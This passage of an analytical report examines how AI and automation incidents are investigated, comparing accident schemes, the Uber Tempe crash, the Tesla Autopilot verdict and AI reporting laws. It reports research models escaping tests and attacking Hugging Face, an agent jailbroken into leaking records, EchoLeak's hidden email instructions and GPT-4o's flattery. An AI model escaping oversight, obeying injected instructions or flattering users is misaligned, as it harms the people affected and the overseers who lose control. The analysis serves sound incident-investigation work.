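The main evidence comes from journalists. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. The reporters saw messages, but their account of what followed relies on staff who spoke anonymously. The Decoder's *New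 reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* adds, citing Reuters' sources, that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

If these reports are accurate, they establish haste, but it is an inference that competitors caused it. A company can want to release a model on time because of a rival, but also because of customers, investors or its own plans. The research model that drove the attack was also not meant for release, so a release date could have affected this run only indirectly, through a general practice such as leaving tests unmonitored to save time.

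Commentators have gone further than the reporting. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, told the reporters that OpenAI's security seemed to be what one would expect from a lab "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". The AI critic Gary Marcus subtitled his post *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) "They raced ahead, anyway". Both may be right, but Saxe was judging from outside OpenAI and Marcus was drawing on the reporters' article. *OpenAI çalışanları güvenlik risklerine karşı uyarmış*, in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, also repeats that article, so it adds no evidence.

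Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, and blamed very bad security and sloppy training. But they note that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. This could mean that all four companies were racing, or that such models are hard to contain at any speed. An OpenAI employee quoted by The Decoder said it was impossible to patch everything that a creative AI can do.

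The incident supports part of the chain that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. OpenAI's own account documents organisational failures that contributed to a loss of control, but the evidence that a race led to those failures consists of the reported emails and inference. Later events don't settle whether it did. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training at what it calls significant cost, which shows that a company can slow down while its rivals continue, at least after a public embarrassment.

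An investigator would still have to find out why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and who had decided not to monitor the tests. If the staff did not understand what they were seeing, a race explains little about their decision, though it might still explain the missing monitors. Sidhu and colleagues include approval and escalation procedures among the records that investigators need. Some of the people who could explain them have now left. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI's firing of safety staff involved in the investigation became a public dispute in October 2026, when three former employees published a letter and the company answered it.

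## Contributing-factor schemes

Most of the open questions about the Hugging Face incident are about people, such as why on-call staff let a run continue and who decided not to monitor the tests. A causal chain can include such decisions, but the method doesn't prompt investigators to look for them. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial accidents therefore often work through a list of levels, from the person nearest the accident up to managers and sometimes regulators. At each level they ask which conditions made the accident more likely or worse, and they record these as contributing factors whether or not they would call any of them the main cause.

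### Gaps that line up

The British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known model of how such factors combine. In it, an organisation has several layers of defence, each with gaps, and an accident happens when the gaps line up and a hazard passes through all the layers. Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier and that may go unnoticed for years.

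In the retailer case, the fraudster is the hazard, and the defences are testing, the model's training to refuse, narrow access to records, and an alarm. The excessive access and the cut in testing are latent conditions. An active failure is harder to find, since no employee did anything wrong on the day of the leak, and the closest thing to one is the model's failure to refuse.

The picture is easy to remember, which is probably why so many safety managers use it. But it doesn't show an investigator which gaps to look for, and people who think of the layers as separate may overlook a common-cause failure such as the retailer's cut in testing.

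### HFACS

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's picture into a coding scheme for US military aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has 19 categories on four levels:

1. **Unsafe acts**, such as a pilot's misjudged landing or broken rule.
2. **Preconditions for unsafe acts**, such as fatigue or bad weather.
3. **Unsafe supervision**, such as scheduling an inexperienced crew for a difficult flight.
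4. **Organisational influences**, such as budget cuts, time pressure or a poor safety climate.

Coders tick every category for which they find evidence, so HFACS is a form of multi-label coding. Unlike a flat list of labels, its levels also show how far up the organisation each factor lies.

In HFACS, an accident begins with an unsafe act by one of the organisation's own people, so the scheme fits the retailer's leak awkwardly. It has no category for the fraudster, and a coder could record the agent's failure to refuse as an unsafe act only by treating software as an operator. The upper levels fit better. The approval of the agent's access to every record belongs under unsafe supervision, and the cut in testing belongs under organisational influences, which include time pressure. The original scheme has no category for the rival's launch, though some later versions add a fifth level for influences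 from outside the organisation.

### AcciMap

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in the 1990s that competition and cost pressure gradually push organisations towards the limit of safe operation, while each manager sees only a small part of this shift. His AcciMap diagram has a row for each level of society, usually government, regulators, company management, technical management, the people and events directly involved, and the equipment. The investigator places each decision or event in its row and draws arrows to show what influenced what.

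An AcciMap can show the rival's launch near the top, with an arrow to the retailer's new launch date and another from there to the cut in testing. Filling in the upper rows also leads an analyst to ask why no regulator required a minimum amount of testing before launch, which none of the five factors covers.

AcciMap has no fixed list of categories within each row. This lets investigators record whatever a case contains, but it makes cases hard to count by factor. One investigator could describe a pressure as "rival's launch" and another could describe the same pressure as "no testing standard", and someone comparing their maps would have to decide whether these were the same factor.

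### STAMP

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which attributes accidents to inadequate control instead of chains of failures. An accident can therefore happen even if no component breaks. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which applies STAMP to the governance of algorithms, describes it as a hierarchy of controllers that act on the processes below them and receive feedback. A controller can be software, a human operator, a manager or a regulator.

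An analyst would start from a rule the retailer needed to enforce, for instance that the agent shows customers only their own records. Managers controlled the launch, engineers controlled the permissions, and the agent controlled each reply. When managers cut adversarial testing, they lost their feedback on how the agent behaved under attack and decided to launch without knowing how weak it was.

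STAMP's control structures consist of loops, so it can describe mutual influence that a fault tree cannot. The table compares how the four approaches would record the retailer's leak.

| Factor | Reason's model | HFACS | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | the hazard | no category | an outsider's act, near the bottom | a disturbance that the controls should handle |
| No refusal | a gap in a defence | an unsafe act, if software counts as an operator | an event, near the bottom | an unsafe action by a controller |
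| Excessive access | a latent condition | unsafe supervision | technical management | a missing limit on the agent |
| Testing cut | a latent condition | organisational influence | company management | lost feedback |
| Rival's launch | no place of its own | no category in the original | market pressure, near the top | outside pressure on a controller |

### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board had legal powers and 20 months to carry out such an investigation of the fatal Uber crash of March 2018. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk.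 An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and takes her for a vehicle. |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | It reclassifies her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and, by design, holds back from braking for one second. |
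| about 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to plan a gentle slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away. |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph. |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

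The Board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It then listed five contributing factors and attributed the first three to an inadequate safety culture in Uber's self-driving unit.

| Contributing factor | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks | the unit had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager |
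| Uber's ineffective oversight of operators | cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos |
| Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails | about five months earlier the company had gone from two operators per car to one |
| The pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired | a high level of methamphetamine in her blood |
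| The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing | no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it tested on public roads |

### What the probable cause leaves out

Someone who read only the probable cause would learn that the operator had looked at her phone, and would probably classify the crash with thousands of other distracted-driving crashes. She was certainly careless. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, even though Uber banned phones. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have prevented the crash.

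But her job was to watch a machine that nearly always drove correctly, and she had completed the route 73 times with the system in control. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at this task and get worse as the automation improves. Uber also had reason to know that its operators used phones. In the eleven months up to February 2018, its occasional video checks caught 18 operators doing so, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. The true number was probably higher, because the Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators and the checks usually followed a report.

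The reader would also not learn that Uber disabled Volvo's standard emergency braking system whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the emergency brake enabled. The car avoided her in 17, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Disabling the brake therefore seems to pass the but-for test about as well as the operator's phone use does.

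Yet the brake is not on the list of contributing factors either. It appears only among the report's 19 findings, where the Board writes that disabling it "increased the risks" of testing on public roads. The Board uses "contributed to the crash" for other failures, such as Uber's neglect of automation complacency. The phrase "inadequate safety risk assessment" could be read to include the disabled brake, but a coder who worked from the one-paragraph summary would have no reason to read it that way.

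The Board's recommendations depend little on the probable cause. None of the six is about this operator's conduct. Two went to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The contributing factors do not include NHTSA, although the findings criticise its voluntary system of safety reports.

In a separate statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that complacency affected Uber as well as the operator, because the company removed the second person from the car when everything seemed to be going well. He also wrote that more than 90 per cent of crashes are typically related to driver error. Jennifer Homendy, who was also on the Board at the time, later asked the Department of Transportation to stop using a similar figure.

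### Whether competition contributed

Competitive pressure does not appear in the probable cause, the contributing factors or the 19 findings. But in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars.

The NTSB gives technical reasons for what the engineers did. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Uber's system delayed braking for a second so that it or the operator could deal with false alarms. The two accounts are compatible, since engineers can want to avoid false alarms both to prevent jolts and to help the car compare well with its rivals.

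After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's command takes priority. By December 2018, Volvo's automatic braking stayed on during tests. The obstacles were real but took at most nine months to overcome. Haste may explain why nobody had overcome them earlier, but so may a belief that the operator was enough protection.

The best evidence of commercial motives is Uber's explanation for dropping the second operator. Uber told the investigators that a new tablet had simplified the work and that using one operator allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. This is mixed evidence that the race influenced Uber's decision, because Cruise was in the same race and kept its second operator. An AcciMap would have given the investigators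 a row for considering the race. The Board may have considered it and found nothing it could establish, but its findings don't show whether it did.

### A scheme for AI agents

The schemes above were developed for aviation and factories. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapt the approach to AI agents. They distinguish three types of factor and, for each type, identify the records an investigator would need to check whether it contributed.

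| Type | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools) | the system's documentation and change logs, and logs from the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | how the user defined the task, the tools, and the information the agent took in | user prompts, the web pages or emails the agent read, and records of its tools |
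| Cognitive errors | failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | the model's written reasoning, its replies and its actions |

Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm and arise from the other two types. The term describes observable flaws in an agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks as people do. This category solves the problem HFACS had with the retailer's leak, because it covers the failure to refuse without treating the software as a human pilot.

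An investigator needs records of what the model wrote and did to test for a cognitive error, but its written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and the records may not be kept. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If the retailer had noticed its leak two months later, the conversation might already have been deleted.

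The scheme's example is EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The missing filter was a system factor, the malicious email was a contextual factor, and the model also made a cognitive error. It either mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they were not and followed them anyway. Public information does not show which happened, and the two errors call for different training.

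The paper acknowledges that system and contextual factors can overlap. Its example is an agent's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, which is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. The paper advises using whichever category best suggests a remedy, or both. That is sensible for one investigation, but it would make totals across investigations hard to interpret, because an engineer who can change the reward function and a manager who can only reword the task would put the same factor in different categories.

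Several causes of the same type can also combine. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company thought that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might together have caused this. All of these changes are system factors, so a coder who ticked that box once would record a single cause.

### A place for the organisation and the market

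Ezell and his co-authors describe HFACS in their introduction, including its top level of organisational influences, but their own scheme has no such level. Their detailed list of factors has no entry for a management decision, a schedule, a budget or a competitor. In the main text they name excessive access to tools as a contextual factor and warn that attackers could exploit it, but they leave it out of the detailed list. An investigator who worked from that list could finish the retailer case having recorded only the jailbreak and the model's weakness.

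The scheme could count the cut in testing as a system factor, which it defines as a choice in design or development, and investigators can add factors to its list. But the evidence it calls for would rarely lead anyone to a decision by management. Change logs show what engineers changed and when, but not that managers moved the launch date or why. Sidhu and colleagues ask for a wider set of records, including registers of the risks the organisation assumed and records of how it divided responsibility for oversight. Even these would show competitive pressure only if somebody had written it down.

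Other schemes for AI differ on this point. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and record the cause, warning signs and controls for each. Its sources of failure include human and organisational processes and governance, with examples such as unclear rules for escalating a problem and weak control over changes. These categories cover the retailer's cut in testing and perhaps the excessive access.

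Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, point out that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC has a field for an incident's causes, and propose one for "root causes or contributing factors". For telecoms and energy networks, they offer four categories: misconfigured AI, errors in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, security vulnerabilities, and human-related errors such as design flaws and poor oversight. A rushed launch would have to be classed as a human-related error, which would make it look like an individual's mistake.

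*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is about much larger harms, but it contains the closest match to the retailer's upper levels. It describes how organisational failure can open the way to other dangers. Its examples are weak permissions that expand access, evaluation that misses dangerous behaviour, and incentives that favour deployment despite unresolved doubts. The analyst has to trace how these failures connect and not blame only the model or its operator. This puts the incentive to deploy inside the organisation, where an investigator has the best chance of finding evidence of it.

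### STAMP and AI

Recent work on AI uses STAMP more than the other schemes, mostly to look for hazards before any harm occurs, with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst draws the controllers and the feedback between them, then asks how each control action could become unsafe, for example by coming too late or not at all.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that such a diagram would also speed up the response to a serious incident, because investigators could start from it. They would then use Causality Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), a related method for studying accidents. Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, all of which involved regulators as well as companies.

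*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that an earlier application of STPA to an AI system found causal factors that less structured methods may miss. It also cautions that no hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every hazard. Finding additional factors is encouraging but doesn't show that they would have caused an accident.

A chain-of-events account of the Hugging Face incident lists the missing monitors and the alert that did not stop the run as two successive missed chances. A CAST analysis would classify the first as missing feedback and the second as a failure to act on feedback.

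### Whether coders agree

HFACS, which has 19 categories, is useful for statistics only if different coders apply it alike, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) reported a kappa of 0.71, but Wiegmann and Shappell had designed the scheme themselves. *Pilot Error and Its Relationship with Higher Organizational Levels* (Li and Harris, 2006) coded 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and reported kappas from 0.44 to 0.83, depending on the category. *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF Safety Classification System* (Olsen and Shorrock, 2010) tested a version that the Australian military uses and found agreement too low to rely on.

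The raw agreement percentages look better than the kappas because most categories are rare. Suppose two coders each tick "inadequate supervision" in a tenth of accidents and agree on 90 per cent of cases. Chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, mostly from both leaving the box empty, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) say in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* that traditional methods of HFACS coding are limited in consistency and scale, and they train a small language model to do the coding instead. They judge the model by exact match, which is a harsh standard because every category must be right. If two coders agreed 95 per cent of the time on each of the 19 categories, and agreement on each category was independent of the others, their full sets would match in only about 38 per cent of accidents. Automation would make the coding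 more uniform, but a model trained on the work of inconsistent coders has no better standard to learn from.

These figures come from aviation, where investigators write long reports and coders know what a pilot is supposed to do. Coders of AI incidents would usually have much shorter accounts, and they would first have to decide whether an AI agent can commit an unsafe act.

### Finding what the scheme lists

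In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual assumed a model of how accidents happen, and that model guided which factors investigators looked for. Since organisations tend to fix what investigators find, the model also affects the remedies.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar objection to STAMP. An analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst draws, and the more detailed it is, the more easily people will wrongly assume that a system that passes is safe. The paper still regards STAMP as promising because it brings regulators and management into the analysis, but leaves open how useful STAMP is for AI.

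Investigators who use different schemes for AI agents can attribute the same leak to different factors. One who follows Ezell et al. will find flaws in prompts and tools, while one who follows HFACS will find flaws in supervision.

Investigators without a scheme have blind spots too. They tend to favour deliberate acts and broken rules, and in Tempe they would have identified the operator's phone use and little else. Critics can at least see what a written scheme omits. Investigators can also apply two schemes to the same case and re-examine any factor that only one of them covers. This takes more work, so it makes sense mainly for serious harms.

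A scheme that lists organisational factors can also mislead, because almost any organisation has some weakness that an investigator could call poor safety culture. The NTSB cites Uber's failure to enforce its drug-testing policy as an example of the company's inadequate safety culture, but concludes that operator impairment played no part in the crash. The lapse is fair evidence of how the company treated its rules, but enforcing that rule would not have saved the pedestrian. By contrast, regular checks of the operator videos, which Uber rarely watched, might have caught the operator with her phone weeks earlier, or deterred her. An investigator can guard against vague findings by asking whether the harm would have happened without each factor (the but-for test).

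### Too many causes to blame anyone

The other common objection is that a long list dilutes responsibility. If the operator, the company, the pedestrian and the state all contributed, each can blame the others. This has some force with AI systems, where developers, deployers and users already divide the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that divided responsibility can support effective checks when roles and powers to intervene are clear, but becomes a weakness when there are gaps between the roles. On this view, a list of factors is harmless, or even helpful, as long as it shows who controlled each one.

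Many investigators also answer that blame is not their job. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. These rules are based on the idea that people speak more openly when their words can't be used to sue them. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, notes that CAST also deliberately avoids blame and is used to examine how and why an accident happened, not who caused it. But insurers, courts and regulators need to know who was responsible and for how much, so the proposal would have one record support two separate analyses.

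A simpler safeguard is to address each remedy to somebody who can carry it out, as the Board did. The results in Tempe were uneven. By the time of the report, Uber had created an independent safety department, gone back to two operators and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away. Arizona still had no process for reviewing companies' safety plans before they tested on its roads. Uber had a death, a suspended permit and three of the five contributing factors to answer for, so its quicker response doesn't show that the list diluted Arizona's responsibility. Still, a state agency listed last may well have felt less pressure to act.

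## Reporting duties and liability when causes combine

The NTSB can leave fault to others. Legislators decide which incidents companies must report, and courts decide who pays for the harm. If legislators write a reporting duty around one kind of cause, a company may not have to report a harm that several causes produced together, and regulators may then have no record of it.

### Triggers defined by harm and triggers defined by cause

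The EU AI Act requires companies to report any "serious incident". It defines this as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The kind of cause hardly matters, so if a patient dies because an AI system misread a scan, the death counts whether the fault lay in the training data, the hospital's settings or both.

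California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident". The legislature listed four kinds, which Sidhu and colleagues set out in full.

| Kind | Cause | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | someone gets at the model's weights without permission | death or bodily injury |
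| Catastrophe | any that makes up a "catastrophic risk" | harm from that risk |
| Loss of control | the developer loses control of the model | death or bodily injury |
| Deception | the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | none, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and only specific types of risk qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

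The last row is the best argument for defining a trigger by cause, because such a trigger obliges a developer to report dangerous behaviour before anybody gets hurt. The EU's definition requires no report until the harm has happened. But with a trigger defined by cause, a developer has to settle what caused an event before it knows whether it must report it, and it has only 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury). The EU's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires less certainty. A company must report as soon as it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

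The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much can depend on SB 53's wording. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars, so deception is the only remaining ground for calling it a critical safety incident. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, but it is arguable whether they deceived OpenAI, and whether a test of hacking skill was "designed to elicit" what they did. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that the attack, by about 700 AI agents, was not a critical safety incident.

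New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), uses California's definition of an incident. The two states will therefore collect comparable reports but miss the same incidents. An earlier version of the act defined incidents by harm, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

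### How far "indirectly" reaches

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official reading of "directly or indirectly". It treats an incident as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This is the but-for test, adjusted to consider the harm in its concrete form and to allow for probability. Allowing for probability helps because no log can show what would have happened otherwise.

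Describing the harm "in its concrete form" solves the problem of pre-emption, because Adams's theft would not have happened without Adams, even though Brown was about to commit a similar one. But a harm described so precisely has a great many causes. The rival's launch would be one of them even if it changed only the date of the retailer's leak.

In most of the Commission's examples of indirect causation, somebody acts on a wrong output. A doctor relies on a faulty analysis of a scan, or an employer considers only the applicants that a biased system has approved. But the Commission says causation should count only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and not if the incident was due to users' "unexpected errors".

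The rule therefore makes exceptions for misuse and human error, though it seemed to ignore causes. Suppose the doctor accepted the analysis without looking at the scan. The provider would call that an unexpected error, but the research on automation that the NTSB cited after the Tempe crash suggests that such errors are to be expected. The provider is the first to judge whether the error was expected, and it has an interest in the answer.

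The Commission also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. On that reading, a system that harms people while working as its makers planned may never trigger a report. Hoffmann's integration harms, such as those from the Starbucks scheduling tool, come from systems working as planned.

This guidance is still a draft as far as public documents show. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, when the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. The EU has since postponed those duties in a package of amendments called the Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so its reporting duty will presumably start on those dates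 too.

### What a report has to say about causes

Once a reporting duty applies, how much anyone learns about a compound harm depends on what the report contains. California requires very little. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to list contributing factors. It would meet the requirement by reporting only that someone stole the weights and a person was injured, even if it had skipped a security review to launch on time.

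Few people will be able to check the reports, because the public cannot obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Legislators and the governor can see them, though passages that companies call trade secrets may be removed. The state's emergency services office will publish a yearly summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the office counts incidents by the four kinds, its totals will have the same problems as other statistics that give each incident only one label.

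The EU goes further, requiring a provider covered by Article 73 to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft includes changes to settings and log files. So if the retailer's agent were a high-risk system, an engineer would have to tell the authorities before narrowing its access on the afternoon of the leak. Investigators often lose evidence through such changes, and the rule requires only notice, not permission, though even that may seem bureaucratic when another thief could use the open access.

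Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under Commitment 9 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to report the chain of events that led, directly or indirectly, to the incident. They also commit to provide a root-cause analysis that describes the model outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including user inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

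This rule comes closer than the others to requiring a compound cause, but it defines the root cause as whatever made the model produce its output. In the retailer case, the analysis would cover the jailbreak and the model's failure to refuse. The excessive access did not affect what the model wrote, so it belongs only in the chain of events. The model's developer might not know about the access, because the retailer set the permissions and cut the testing.

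### The retailer's leak under each rule

The Commission notes that the duty to report AI incidents may overlap with the rule on personal data breaches in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

| Rule | Who must report | Would anyone have to report the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | provider of a high-risk system | probably not, because a shop's customer-service agent is unlikely to be high-risk |
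| Article 55 and the code of practice | developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | perhaps, if the agent runs on such a model and the leak counts as a serious breach of fundamental rights |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | frontier developers | no |
| GDPR, Article 33 | whoever controls the personal data | yes, unless the leak poses little risk to the customers |

The AI rules mostly would not cover the leak, but the older law would, because it applies when data is lost. Since that law was not written with AI in mind, the resulting record might not mention that a chatbot disclosed the data.

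Suppose the stolen records include home addresses, and a stalker uses one to find and seriously injure a customer. Serious injury is one of the EU's four results, so if the system were high-risk, its provider would have to decide whether the agent had "indirectly" led to the injury. By the but-for test it did, although none of the Commission's examples has a criminal between the system and the harm. The injury changes nothing under SB 53, because nobody touched the model's weights and an agent that obeys the wrong person is not what most people mean by loss of control.

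### How a jury divided a Tesla crash

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility instead of choosing one cause, and the court uses the percentages to work out who pays what.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and was looking for it when he ran a stop sign at 65 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

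McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and their case against Tesla went to trial. Tesla usually blames the driver in such cases, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge largely rejected it before trial, ruling that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

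| | Jury's figure | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

The 33 per cent applies only to compensation, which is about 18 per cent of what Tesla owes. Punitive damages punish the defendant, so the jury set them for Tesla alone. But the split of fault could have affected them indirectly. Tesla (2025), in a motion for a new trial, argued that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded *after* the reduction for fault, which would be about $128 million. Three times the unreduced compensation would be $387 million, well above the punitive award.

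Tesla also argued that McGee was the "sole but-for and proximate cause" of the crash. McGee had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention, which makes his inattention a but-for cause but not necessarily the only one. To show that it was the only one, Tesla also had to establish that a better car would not have prevented the crash.

The plaintiffs' experts had proposed three improvements: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, using a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla answered that McGee had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator, had ignored an audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, and was steering the car himself. It also said its tests showed that none of the best 2019 cars could have avoided the crash.

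The tests are good evidence about braking, though they are Tesla's own. They provide little evidence about the other two proposals, whose effect depends on how McGee would have behaved if the car had refused to engage Autopilot or had noticed that he was looking down. The experts could only estimate this, and Tesla called their answers speculation. Tesla's claim that nothing would have changed such a reckless driver's behavior is also an estimate.

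In 2026 the judge refused to order a new trial and left the whole award in place (CarComplaints.com, *Benavides v. Tesla*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, where it again blames the recklessness of the driver, McGee (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

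The crash resembles the one in Tempe, where the person who was supposed to be supervising an automated car was also distracted. The NTSB named that operator's inattention as the probable cause, and a coder allowed only one label would probably have chosen McGee's inattention too. The jury's verdict recorded both the driver's conduct and the car's design as causes, and awarded damages for the design.

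Jurors reached the 33 per cent figure by comparing how badly each party behaved, and another jury could reasonably have said 20 per cent or 50. The figure does not measure how much of the crash the design caused. If the crash needed both the design and the driver's recklessness, no evidence could determine a unique share for each. Tesla's motion argued that McGee's share should be "much closer to 100% than 67%", which is also a claim about blame.

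Liability also depends on who was harmed. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, according to Marquette University Law School, whereas Benavides Leon was a bystander. If McGee had sued, his own 67 per cent share of the fault would have reduced his compensation. In many American states, a plaintiff who is more than half at fault receives nothing, so the same division of fault could have cost Tesla $243 million or nothing, depending on who sued and where.

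### Misuse as a defence

A manufacturer can also argue that a user's misuse of the product is a complete defence. Tesla cited a Florida ruling that if the person responsible for an injury intentionally misused a product, the jury may not consider whether the product was the proximate cause. OpenAI has also raised misuse in another case.

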